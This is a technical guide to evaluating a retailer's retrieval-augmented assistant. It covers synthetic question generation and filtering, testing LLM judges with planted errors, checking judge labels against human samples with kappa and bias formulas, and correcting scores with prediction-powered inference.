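A simple program usually removes duplicate questions. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write science questions and removed any that scored 88 or more out of 100 against another on a measure of shared words. This kind of matching misses paraphrases and can remove questions that differ in one important word. For example, "How long do I have to return a sale item?" and "How long do I have to return a full-price item?" score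 about 93, so the program would remove one even if the shop had a different deadline for each. Comparing the reference answers as well would keep both questions.

### What the filters wrongly remove

*Round-trip consistency* tests whether a search using a question finds the passage the model wrote it from. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) uses an embedding model to turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It keeps the question only if the closest passage is its source.

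The filter is good at removing vague questions such as "How long until it runs out?" It also removes good questions whose source passage is hard to retrieve, for example because the customer's words differ from those on the help page. "Do I get cash for my bargain coat?" shares almost no words with the passage above, and a page about payment methods might rank first. A question can also fail because another page answers it equally well and ranks higher.

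This matters most when the assistant uses the same search as the filter. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions, of which 920 are sound, and the search puts the right passage first for 800 of the sound questions and none of the 80 unsound ones. The filter keeps those 800, and the assistant's search scores perfectly on them because every question on which it failed has been deleted. Its true score is 800 out of the 920 sound questions, or 87 percent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use their synthetic pairs to train judges, where losing some hard questions does less harm than it does in a test of retrieval.

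The retailer could run the filter with a different search method, or accept the source passage anywhere in the first ten results. It could also have staff look at the failures, or sort questions by difficulty instead of deleting the hard ones. *GRADE* (Lee, Kwon and Jin) grades each question by how many reasoning steps it needs and how far its meaning is from that of the supporting text.

In a *support check*, a model reads the passage, the question and the answer, and decides whether the passage supports the answer. This would catch the invented exchange policy. In one such check, printed in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025), the model is instructed to reject vague questions, any mention of "the text", and answers that it can't extract directly from the passage. It gives a short reason and then a yes or no.

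A strict support check also rejects answers that need a step of inference. The answer to "My sale jacket came five weeks ago, can I still return it?" is no, but the page doesn't say so directly, and the judge has to work out that 35 days is past the 30-day limit. Answers that draw on two pages can also fail the check. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* notes that most fact-checking tools work best when a claim matches a short quotation or a single document. The questions that pass are therefore likely to be easier than those customers ask.

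The choice of model for the filter can favour some systems over others. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in general terms in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*. For the science benchmark, for example, Schroeder and colleagues had three models check each pair and dropped the pairs on which they disagreed. One of the three, OSS 120b, then came first among the nine models they ran on the finished test. The disagreements removed 45 middle-school questions, about 4 percent, and the top three models were within a point of each other on their first attempts, so the choice of checking models could easily have decided their order.

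A *closed-book check* puts the question to one or more models without the document and removes the question if they answer correctly, since it can't show whether the assistant read the page. In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) reduced the problem in advance by writing questions about 50 Wikipedia pages on events after the model's training data ended. A retailer's new policy helps in the same way only where it is unusual. For example, a model will correctly guess that returned items must have their tags on, because most shops require this.

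Lucky guesses remove more questions, because a model that doesn't know the answer to a yes-or-no question will still be right about half the time. The remaining questions overrepresent unusual rules and leave out much of what customers ask every day. The retailer should drop guessable questions if it wants to find out whether the assistant uses its sources, but keep them if it wants to estimate how often customers get a correct answer. The simplest solution is to mark the guessable questions and report scores with and without them.

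### What the main tools control

Ragas, ARES, DataMorgana and YourBench come up often in this work. All four tools start from documents, but they let the team control different things.

*Testset Generation for RAG* describes how Ragas generates questions. Ragas first builds a *knowledge graph*, which links passages that share names or topics. It then follows these links to find passages that belong in one question. For instance, the page on sale returns and the page on gift cards both mention store credit, so Ragas could use them to write "Can I buy a gift card with the credit from a sale return?" The team can also set the length and style of the questions and the weight of each question type.

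DataMorgana doesn't use a graph. The team using it describes kinds of users and questions in plain language and sets the share of each. For each question-answer pair, the tool draws one option from each category, adds a random document, has a model write three candidates, and keeps one that passes its filter. The general-purpose question categories alone give 32 combinations: factual or open-ended, with or without background about the user, four styles of phrasing, and wording close to or far from the document's. Filice and colleagues found that this produced more varied questions than three other methods, though they built the tool. The organisers of a 2025 competition for RAG systems used it with seven sets of question categories, including one for spelling and grammar mistakes, according to the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025).

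ARES produces a set of trained judges and uses synthetic questions only to train them. It needs a set of passages, at least five example questions with answers, and about 150 human labels. YourBench is for teams that want a new test on a subject of their choice. It gives each question-answer pair citations that a reader or a program can check against the source document.

| Tool | What the team sets | Check on the generated pairs |
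|---|---|---|
| Ragas | Question types and their weights, length, style, kind of user | The guide to the generator describes none |
| ARES | Example questions and answers | The question has to retrieve its source passage first |
| DataMorgana | Kinds of user and question, and the share of each | A filter checks the instructions, the categories and whether the answer is faithful to the document |
| YourBench | Source documents | Citations to the source text |

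Control over the mix of question types matters because the performance of common search methods can differ significantly from one type to another, as *Know Your RAG* (2024) found. Suppose the retailer's search finds the right page for 95 percent of short factual questions and 70 percent of vague ones. Its overall score is 90 percent if 80 percent of the test questions are factual, and 82.5 percent if the two types are evenly split. That difference comes only from the mix the team chose in the settings. Without real traffic the team can't know which mix is right, so the score for each type is more informative than the total.

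DataMorgana also limits what a team can learn about retrieval. It labels at most two passages as the correct sources for a question (*UiS-IAI@LiveRAG*, 2025), so an assistant that finds the answer in a third passage gets no credit for it.

A team without documents can still generate questions. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers, recommends listing a few ways in which requests vary and writing 20 combinations by hand, such as "billing problem, frustrated, second message". A model then produces more combinations and, in a separate call, turns each into a request. The guide warns that asking a model directly for test questions gives generic, repetitive ones. This method supplies no reference answers, so people or a judge have to assess the system's replies.

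### Why a reference answer can be better than the assistant's

A language model can write reference answers for grading a model at least as capable as itself, because the labelling model has an easier job. When it writes the pair about refunds, it is given the four relevant sentences. The assistant receives only the customer's question and has to find those sentences among hundreds of pages. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) relies on this difference when it generates test requests. The model writes each request about a chosen document, so the researchers know in advance which document and which piece of information make up the correct answer, even when the request is deliberately vague.

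The advantage applies to finding the right passage, but not to understanding it. If the passage is confusing about postage, the labelling model and the assistant may misread it in the same way, and the test will count a wrong reply as correct.

Fixing the answer before writing the question removes more of this risk. *KG-QAGen* (2025) generates questions from structured versions of financial agreements, some of which require combining several lists. Once such facts are in a table, a program can find which companies appear in two agreements, and the model only has to write the question.

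The retailer could do this with its orders. A program picks an order for a sale jacket that cost $60 and arrived on 12 March. It adds 30 days to get 11 April and subtracts $5 to get $55 of store credit. The labelling model then turns the record into a question: "My sale jacket came on 12 March. What's the last day I can send it back, and how much credit will I get?" The assistant has to find the rules and do both calculations. The reference answer comes from code that staff can test once and reuse for thousands of orders. The labelling model can still word the question wrongly, for example by leaving out "sale", and then the reference answer no longer fits.

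Sometimes a program can check the result directly, without a reference text or human labels. In an example from hamel.dev, a test asks an assistant that manages contacts to add a person, then queries the database to see whether exactly one matching record exists. Mathematics and programming allow the same approach, and Zhang and colleagues list "tool-verified generation" among the standard ways of making data for them.

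All these answers depend on the accuracy of the documents or records behind them. AWS describes a company whose dress-code document included casual Fridays. A model would correctly turn that into a question and answer, but a personnel specialist who reviewed the pair noticed that the company had never adopted the policy. A support check or a quotation could not have revealed the error, because the answer matched its source.

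### Planting errors to test the judge

A team that knows the right answer can also produce replies it knows are wrong and use them to test its judge. The retailer takes 50 correct replies and has a model change one thing in each, so that 30 days becomes 60, store credit becomes a refund to the customer's card, or the postage charge disappears. If the judge marks 44 of the 50 as incorrect, it catches 88 percent of these errors, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The team should also make 50 harmless changes, such as replacing "store credit" with "credit to spend in our shop", because a judge that rejects every reply would catch all the planted errors.

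The wrong answers have to be plausible. Saad-Falcon and colleagues took half of theirs from unrelated passages and had a model write the other half to contradict the right answer. Rejecting a reply about gift wrapping when the customer asked about refunds is very weak evidence that a judge can catch plausible errors.

They also tested whether the judges could rank whole systems. They mixed right and wrong examples in known proportions to create nine mock systems with success rates from 70 to 90 percent, 2.5 points apart. Nine systems make 36 pairs, and the trained judges, before any correction with human labels, put between 31 and 36 of these in the right order, depending on the dataset and the quality measured. That is impressive for systems so close together, but the wrong examples were passages and answers drawn at random, sometimes from the same document and sometimes from a different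 one, and real mistakes are often subtler. On mock systems built from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations about encyclopedia topics, the judge of answer relevance was right 96.1 percent of the time. On 707 examples from the same collection in which people had marked whether the generated answer was faithful to its source, the judge of faithfulness was right only 62.5 percent of the time. This isn't a clean comparison, because relevance and faithfulness are different qualities, but it is still a strong reason not to assume that a judge catches natural errors as often as planted ones.

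A model asked to plant an error in an answer can also fail to do so. Es and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer questions "in an incomplete manner" and had two people compare the results with its normal answers. Their automatic relevance score favored the same answer as the people in 78 percent of cases. The figure for faithfulness was 95 percent, in a test where ChatGPT wrote the weaker answers without the source page. They attributed the lower figure to the often subtle differences between the answers, and the two people disagreed with each other about relevance in roughly 10 percent of cases. Deleting a specific fact from a correct reply is safer than asking a model to write a worse one, but somebody should still read the results before they are given to the judge.

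### Questions that no document or program settles

These methods can't answer some of the retailer's questions. No help page determines whether a reply to an angry customer has the right tone, or whether the assistant should have passed a complaint to a person sooner. For open questions like the one about the damaged parcel, the right reply can't be calculated. Planted errors help only with clear faults, such as a rude sentence, because whether a reply is slightly cold is a matter of opinion. Long research reports are also difficult, because a single sentence may combine several sources to make a claim that none of them makes alone. In all these cases the labelling model has no more information than the system under test, so its answer is only a second opinion.

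A method that starts from a passage also misses unanswerable questions, because it produces only questions that the passage answers. Yet an assistant is most likely to invent a policy when the help pages don't cover the question. Filice and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of their comparison because it is hard to guarantee that no document in a large collection contains the answer. The retailer can create such questions by deleting a passage from a test copy of its help pages and asking the questions written from it. If staff have checked that no other page covers the point, the correct reply is that the assistant doesn't know.

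hamel.dev advises against relying on synthetic data for specialised documents such as legal filings and medical records, for languages with little training data, and wherever nobody can tell if an example is realistic. A medical question may come with a supporting quotation and a plausible answer and still miss the detail that a doctor would ask about first. The pipeline will run as usual on such material, so its output gives no warning that anything is wrong.

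### How many generated answers are wrong, and what review catches

Good measurements of error rates in generated answers are hard to find. Filice and colleagues checked about 200 of their questions by hand and found them close to perfect in wording and relevance. They described the answers as typically faithful to the documents but left a proper study of them for later. This omission is odd because the tool's answers serve as ground truth, and its makers' impression is weak evidence of their accuracy.

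The science benchmark offers some indirect evidence about the accuracy of the reference answers. Schroeder and colleagues rejected and regenerated 4,433 candidates to get 1,078 middle-school questions, and 1,770 to get 1,150 high-school questions. These counts reflect the filters more than the accuracy of the answers, since the filters also covered duplicates and reading level, and the permitted range of reading levels was narrower for middle school. Only one of the finished middle-school questions was "broken", meaning that at most 5 percent of the tested models' answers matched the reference, and this is better evidence. If many references had been wrong, good models would have failed those questions in large numbers, unless they shared the labelling model's mistakes, which seems unlikely to happen often in school science.

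Making the answers this reliable also made the test very easy. Schroeder and colleagues call a question trivial if at least 95 percent of answers to it are correct, and their figures for each topic imply that about 70 percent of the questions at both levels were trivial. Such questions do little to distinguish one model from another.

A former science teacher with ten years' experience then reviewed 240 of the pairs and found that they didn't fully match the school standards they were meant to test, although the three checking models had approved every pair on that point. AWS, which sells services for building such systems, makes a similar point in *Integrating subject matter experts into generative AI evaluation*, where an expert spots an error that only a specialist would notice in a fluent, well-organised response.

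AWS recommends deciding how many pairs to review based on how much harm a wrong answer could cause and how likely that is, but it doesn't suggest percentages. A test set for a chatbot that customers use every day deserves more review than one for an internal prototype. Reviewers compare each pair with its source passage, then correct the pair, delete it or fix the document. In one AWS example, revenue growth is 12 percent in the source but 15 percent in the generated answer. Anyone can catch that error by comparing the two, but catching the abandoned dress code required someone who knew the company.

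A reviewer can quickly check a question and its reference answer against four sentences of text. At two minutes per pair and $60 an hour (both assumptions), reviewing 500 pairs takes nearly 17 hours and costs $1,000, while reviewing a random sample of 100 costs $200. The team can use the sample to estimate how many pairs are bad, but can fix only the bad pairs in it. If 5 percent of the 500 are wrong, reviewers will find about five in the sample and leave about 20 in the test.

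How much do those matter? Let p be the assistant's true accuracy and e the share of wrong reference answers. If a wrong reply seldom happens to match a wrong reference, the measured accuracy is about

p × (1 − e)

If 5 percent of the reference answers are wrong, an assistant that is 90 percent accurate scores 85.5 percent, and a better version that is 94 percent accurate scores 89.3 percent. The gap shrinks only from 4 points to 3.8, so the comparison is barely affected. But both scores are nearly 5 points too low, which could block a release that requires 90 percent.

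Wrong references do more harm as the assistant gets better. At 98 percent accuracy, the assistant appears to fail about 7 questions in 100, and in about 5 of those the reference is wrong. Engineers would spend most of their time investigating mistakes that the assistant didn't make. To catch these errors, staff could check the reference answer whenever the assistant seems to have failed. For 500 questions, they would check about 35 pairs in a little over an hour and find nearly all of the 25 wrong references.

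If staff check only the failures, every correction raises the assistant's score, and they never find the cases where the assistant and the labelling model made the same mistake. The retailer therefore needs the random sample as well. It should also rescore all versions of the assistant with the corrected references, because otherwise the version whose failures were checked will have an unfair advantage.

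## Checking the synthetic labels against a small human sample

Once the judge has marked the retailer's 10,000 outputs, the team needs to check how well its labels match the ones staff would have given. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends validating automated scoring "against human judgements on a representative sample". For the retailer, this is the calibration sample, the 100 outputs that also have a staff label. The calculation takes minutes, but most of what can go wrong happens earlier, when the team picks the outputs and people label them.

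### Drawing and labelling the sample

The team should use a random number generator to pick the 100 outputs from the full 10,000. Labelling 50 outputs that the judge passed and 50 that it failed would cover more of the failures, which are rarer and more interesting, but it would distort the estimates of the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge passes 84 percent of all outputs, and staff would uphold 86 percent of its passes and 75 percent of its fails. Over all 10,000 outputs, the judge catches half of the bad replies and scores the assistant 8 points too high. In the half-and-half sample, it seems to catch 84 percent of the bad replies and to score the assistant 5 points too low. The team can correct this by weighting the passes and fails by their shares of the full 10,000, but only if it recorded how it chose the outputs.

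Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, recommends collecting at least 50 to 100 failures among 200 or more examples, if necessary by having a weaker model write the outputs. This is good advice for a tuning set, because five failures are too few to guide changes to a judge's instruction. Yan also suggests holding back a quarter of the set to test the judge. This guards against overfitting, but the test quarter has the same artificial mix of good and bad replies, so it can't show how far off the judge's overall score is.

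The calibration sample has to stay apart from the tuning set, and the penalty for mixing them can be large. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated directories of code from one to five. After tuning on 15 directories, its scores matched the reference scores exactly on 80 percent of them. On the full set of 54 directories, the same instruction matched on 51.9 percent. If the 54 include the 15, as they seem to, the rate on the other 39 was only about 41 percent. (Part of the drop may have another cause, because the reference scores for those 39 came from a model.)

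In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) counts even informal adjustments as cheating, such as rewording the prompt after glancing at a few disagreements. So if the retailer's team improves the judge after seeing the results, those 100 outputs become tuning data and staff have to label a fresh sample.

Staff should label the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, because reviewing the verdicts instead changes the labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers assign themes to 200 quotes from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York. They scored GPT-4's labels by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the majority view of five people working unaided and 0.79 against five people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.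 People also took longer with the suggestions, at 66 to 91 seconds per quote compared with 54 without them, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from this. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), the match between expert annotators and a model rose from 43.9 to 71.5 percent once the experts saw its suggestions. Both tasks in that study left a lot to interpretation, and staff would probably not change their minds about a 30-day deadline because of a judge's label. But a confident suggestion could easily sway them on whether a reply omits something that would change what the customer does.

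A second staff member then labels some of the same outputs, say 50, without seeing the first person's labels. Where their labels differ, the two people settle on one before anyone looks at the judge's verdict, so that the verdict doesn't influence their choice.

Finally, a program matches the two sets of labels and counts each combination. It needs to count outputs with no readable verdict from the judge separately. Wahi's prototype instead gave them a default score of 3 out of 5. When an automatic rewrite deleted the judge's entire rubric, the judge stopped returning scores. Its average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the 4s and 5s it had been giving, so the software promoted the broken judge.

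### What the two-by-two table shows

Suppose the retailer's 100 outputs come out like this:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: correct | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Staff: incorrect | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

*Agreement* is the share of outputs that the human and the judge label the same way, here 72 + 12 = 84 percent. It is the easiest measure to explain but probably the least informative, because a judge that passed every output would still reach 76 percent.

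*Cohen's kappa* allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the staff and the judge would agree if each kept the same pass rate but ignored the replies. Both would pass a reply 0.76 × 0.84 = 63.84 percent of the time and both would fail it 0.24 × 0.16 = 3.84 percent of the time, so they would agree 67.68 percent of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is 0.1632 / 0.3232, or about 0.505. The judge is therefore about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, while the judge that passes everything has a kappa of zero.

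People often describe kappa values in words, but the same word can refer to different ranges. On the scale Arawjo uses, 0.505 is "moderate" and "substantial" begins at 0.61, whereas Yan calls anything from 0.4 to 0.6 substantial.

Kappa also depends on how good the assistant is. Suppose the assistant improves until 95 percent of its replies are correct, while the judge still passes the same share of good replies and the same share of bad ones. Agreement rises to 92.5 percent and kappa falls to 0.36, although the judge has not changed.

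A team can't assume that a judge's kappa on somebody else's test will hold on its own. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on several public collections. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where people had compared chatbot answers, but came 20th on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85 percent of the time but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Ties probably explain much of this gap, which Norman and colleagues attribute to correcting for chance. Their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. If there were two equally common outcomes, correcting for chance would turn 85 percent agreement into a kappa of 0.70.

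The *true positive rate* is the share of good replies that the judge passes, here 72 of 76, or 94.7 percent. The *true negative rate* is the share of bad replies that it fails, here 12 of 24, or 50 percent. Agreement combines the two rates, but it mostly reflects the true positive rate because good replies outnumber bad ones about three to one. A retailer that worries about misinforming customers should care most about the true negative rate, since the judge passes half of the bad replies.

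Unfortunately, the share of bad replies that the judge catches is also the least certain figure in the table. It is based on 24 bad replies, so its margin of error is 20 points and the true share may be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Halving that margin would take about 400 human labels in total. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system in a comparison, but 30 random replies from this assistant would include only about seven bad ones.

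*Judge bias* is the judge's average score minus the staff's, here 84 − 76 = +8 points. It depends only on the replies where the two disagree: the judge passed 12 that staff failed and failed 4 that staff passed, a difference of 8. The margin of error is 1.96 × √((0.16 − 0.08²) / 100), or 7.7 points, where 0.16 is the share of replies on which they disagreed. The judge's overall bias could therefore be close to zero or nearly 16 points in the assistant's favor.

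Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the bias in terms of the judge's two error rates:

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

b is the true share of correct replies, p is the true positive rate and q is the true negative rate. The first term is the share of all replies that are incorrect but that the judge passes, and the second is the share that are correct but that it fails. For the retailer, this gives 0.5 × 0.24 − 0.053 × 0.76 = 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08.

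Under the formula, the bias changes with b even if the judge's error rates stay fixed, so a team can't correct every future score by subtracting 8 points. For an assistant that is 95 percent correct, this judge's bias would be −2.5 points, because there are few bad replies to pass by mistake and many good ones to fail. If the assistant improved from 76 to 95 percent, the judge's score would rise only from 84 to 92.5. Each real point of improvement raises the judge's score by p + q − 1 points, which is 0.45 here, so a gain of 4 points would show up as less than 2. The error rates may also change if a new version makes new kinds of mistake. A team can use human labels to correct one version's score, but it can't safely use the same labels to correct the next version's.

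### How much bias a given agreement allows

The judges in the table below differ only in the direction of their disagreements with staff. Each judge agrees with staff on 84 of 100 outputs, and staff pass 76 of the outputs in every case.

| Both pass | Only staff pass | Only judge passes | Both fail | Judge's score | Judge bias | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 92% | +16 | 0.43 |
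| 72 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 84% | +8 | 0.505 |
| 68 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 76% | 0 | 0.56 |
| 60 | 16 | 0 | 24 | 60% | −16 | 0.64 |

Judges with the same agreement with the human labels can produce scores anywhere from 60 to 92 percent. Kappa doesn't reveal these errors, since it is highest for a judge whose score is 16 points too low and lower for the judge whose score is exactly right.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, if agreement is r, the bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. It can be that large upward only if the share of correct replies is at most r, and downward only if the share of incorrect replies is at most r. Both conditions hold for the retailer, since 76 and 24 percent are below the 84 percent agreement.

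The worst-case error doubles when comparing two systems, because the judge could overrate one by 1 − r and underrate the other by the same amount. Agreement alone then guarantees the right order only if the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 32 points at 84 percent agreement. Leading models often differ by as little as 2 points, and agreement would have to exceed 99 percent on each model to guarantee their order.

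This is a worst case, since a real judge's mistakes seldom all favor one system and all count against the other. If the bias is the same for both systems, it cancels and the ranking is right, however large the bias. Two versions of the same assistant may come close to this. But in practice the bias differs between systems. Dorner and colleagues had Llama-3 70B supply the answer key for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which it gets 79 percent right, and used that key to rank ten leading models. The ranking was very different from the one under the real key. An agreement figure pooled over all the systems doesn't show whether the bias differs between them.

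### False findings from judges that pass the check

When the bias does differ, a statistical test on the judge's scores can't distinguish it from a difference in quality. Suppose two versions of the retailer's assistant are both 76 percent correct, but the judge overrates the first by 8 points and the second by 12 because the second writes more smoothly. The judge's scores are then 84 and 88 percent. With 10,000 outputs from each version, the margin of error on the difference is about one point, so the test wrongly indicates a clear improvement.

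Arawjo used simulations to measure how often judges' errors lead to false findings. The simulated judges had known biases and known amounts of random error, and they scored groups of outputs that did not really differ. A standard test with the usual 5 percent threshold should then report a difference in 5 percent of trials. With scores from one to five, false findings were most frequent when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, the range that researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The agreement measures included weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The rate of false findings returned to 5 percent only when agreement was above 0.99.

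A judge that agrees better with people can mislead more often, probably because it has less random error to hide its bias. An erratic judge's scores vary so much that a small tilt towards one group rarely shows up as significant. A steady judge with the same tilt agrees better with people on individual outputs, but the test detects its tilt because its scores vary less.

Correct-or-incorrect labels were safer. A higher kappa reduced the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81, about 37 percent of trials still produced false findings. That rate depends on the biases Arawjo built into the simulation, so it isn't the probability that the retailer's next comparison is wrong. Simulated judges without bias produced false findings in about 5 percent of trials, whatever their kappa. A high kappa therefore doesn't justify treating the judge's scores as human ones.

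Real judges did worse under harsher conditions, when Arawjo took collections scored by several models and used a different model's scores for each of two groups. Tests for a difference between the groups then gave false findings 57 to 86 percent of the time on average, depending on the test. A team that upgrades its judge between evaluating two versions of its assistant makes the same kind of comparison, though few researchers would design one deliberately.

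Arawjo also works through a case in which a careful researcher publishes a false finding. The fictional researcher has 860 real essays on four topics, written by American students who were learning English, and wants to know whether writing quality differs by topic. Six models from six providers score every essay from one to five, and the researcher averages their scores. To check the models, two people independently score 30 random essays per topic without knowing which topic each came from. The weighted kappa is 0.66, or "substantial agreement", so the researcher runs the usual tests on the models' scores. The tests show a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), with essays on distance learning scoring 0.17 points below those on positive attitudes.

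Trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. Averaging the scores of six models had not removed this bias. Checking a different sample of essays wouldn't have helped much, since the median kappa over 300 draws was 0.63.

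Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the case shows that a study can reach a false finding even after a good validation, but not how often this happens. Arawjo also wrote the software that the paper recommends for avoiding the problem. Still, the researcher did nearly everything that reviewers ask for, and the false result came from effects of a fraction of a point, which an overall kappa would not have revealed.

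The retailer should therefore estimate the judge's bias separately for each version it compares, but even this check is weak with small samples. With 100 labels per version, the margin of error on the difference between the two biases is about 11 points, so the team would easily miss the 4-point difference in the example above. Labelling both versions' replies to the same 100 requests narrows the margin if the judge tends to make the same mistakes on both.

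### When people disagree with each other

All of these measures treat the staff's labels as the truth. Yan reports, from experience and not from a published study, that kappa between human annotators is often only 0.2 to 0.3, and that tired people can miss half of the defects after reading hundreds of outputs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement of 66 and 63 percent between people in two older collections of chatbot comparisons. The 63 percent comes from MT-Bench and counts ties. It rises to the 81 percent that Zheng and colleagues reported if only comparisons where both people picked a winner are counted.

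Feng and colleagues also found that people's verdicts were inconsistent on up to a third of pairs in harder comparisons, measured by whether a preference survives swapping the two answers. They conclude that human labels may not be a reliable standard, and propose testing judges for consistency instead, which needs no human labels. Consistency is worth checking, but it can't replace the comparison with people. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly from run to run while clearly favouring answers in one position. Swapping the answers would expose that fault, but it wouldn't expose a judge that consistently prefers the wrong answer.

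The retailer can use the 50 outputs that two staff members labelled to estimate how often a flawless judge would agree with the human labels, which is a fairer target than 100 percent. Suppose the two agreed on 45 of the 50. If they make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each is right about 95 percent of the time, so a flawless judge would agree with either of them about 95 percent of the time. The judge's 84 percent is then 11 points below the target, instead of 16. Labels that the two have discussed and settled should be more accurate, so a flawless judge would agree with them more often.

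A team should be careful about concluding that its judge is better than a person. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), three people rated each of 198 answers, and the judge agreed with their average more closely than the people agreed with each other. The paper notes that this is probably because averaging removes individual quirks. A fair test would measure how closely the judge and a second person each agree with one person's labels.

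Collecting more labels averages out random disagreement between people, but it won't remove the difference when two groups consistently judge by different standards. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used a public collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had written of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one model rate the summaries too, and correlated its ratings with each group's average. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on the quality rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

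The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's did, so a bad judge doesn't explain the low correlation with crowdworkers. Moving from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion raised the average correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with crowdworkers near zero. The crowdworkers weren't clicking at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. They seem to have been rating something else. Their scores varied with the article being summarized but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they were useless for ranking the systems.

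Having two people label the same outputs wouldn't reveal this, because both groups were internally consistent. Narayanan tested only one collection and one family of models, and can't say why the groups differed. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second. Even so, a gap this large makes an agreement figure hard to interpret unless the team says who did the labelling. At the retailer, support agents might pass a friendly, accurate reply that a returns specialist would fail for not mentioning store credit. The same judge could look good against one group and poor against the other, so the team has to decide whose standard it wants before it collects any labels.

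### When most of the "human" labels come from a model

A team with very few human labels may be tempted to tune a model on them, have that model label more outputs, and then test other judges against the enlarged set. Wahi did this for the 54 code directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them and settled their disagreements by consensus. The team then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and that model scored the other 39.

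For 72 percent of this test, then, agreement means agreement with another model. Wahi says so plainly and explains that the alternative was no test at all. But elsewhere in the paper, Wahi describes the judge's 51.9 percent match across all 54 directories as agreement "with human experts".

How to interpret such a figure depends on how well the labelling model did on directories it hadn't been tuned on. The 0.3 points don't show this, because they come from the same 15 directories that the team tuned it on, and Wahi's other judge did much worse outside its tuning set. The labelling model may also make the same mistakes as the judges it is used to evaluate. In one of Wahi's examples, a program never released the memory it used, yet a judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert gave it 1. If the labelling model were equally lenient, a lenient judge would score better than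 one that caught the fault.

When each label is either correct or incorrect, we can calculate how much uncertainty comes from checking a judge against another model's labels instead of staff labels. Suppose the retailer's first judge agrees with staff on 84 percent of outputs and labels 1,000 new ones, and a second judge agrees with those labels 90 percent of the time. If the second judge is wrong every time it disagrees with the first, it disagrees with staff on 16 + 10 = 26 percent of outputs. If it is right every time, it disagrees with staff on only 16 − 10 = 6 percent. The second judge's agreement with staff could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 94 percent, and only more labels from staff would narrow that range.

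## Correcting a score with the human labels you have

The retailer's judge passes 86 percent of the 9,900 outputs that staff haven't labelled. The usual formula gives that figure a margin of error of 0.7 points, which accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. In the calibration sample, the judge scored the assistant 8 points higher than staff did, so the simplest correction is to subtract 8 points. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) does this and also calculates how uncertain the result is. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023 for machine-learning predictions of any kind, and people who evaluate language models soon adopted it.

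### Subtracting the judge's bias

The plain version of the method is

estimate = S_rest + (H − S_cal)

S_rest is the judge's average score on the outputs without human labels, H is the average human label in the calibration sample, and S_cal is the judge's average score on that sample. For the retailer, this gives 86 + (76 − 84) = 78 percent.

The variance of the estimate measures how much it would change from one random calibration sample to the next:

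variance = var(s) / (N − n) + var(h − s) / n

N is the number of outputs (10,000) and n is the number with human labels (100). For each output, h is the human label and s is the judge's, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The function var is the average squared distance from the mean, which for labels of 1 and 0 equals the share of ones times the share of zeros. Among the unlabelled outputs, var(s) is 0.86 × 0.14, or 0.120. The difference h − s is zero wherever the judge and staff agree, and its variance is 0.16 − 0.08², or 0.154. The two terms under the square root are 0.000012 and 0.001536, so the margin is 1.96 × √0.001548, or 7.7 points.

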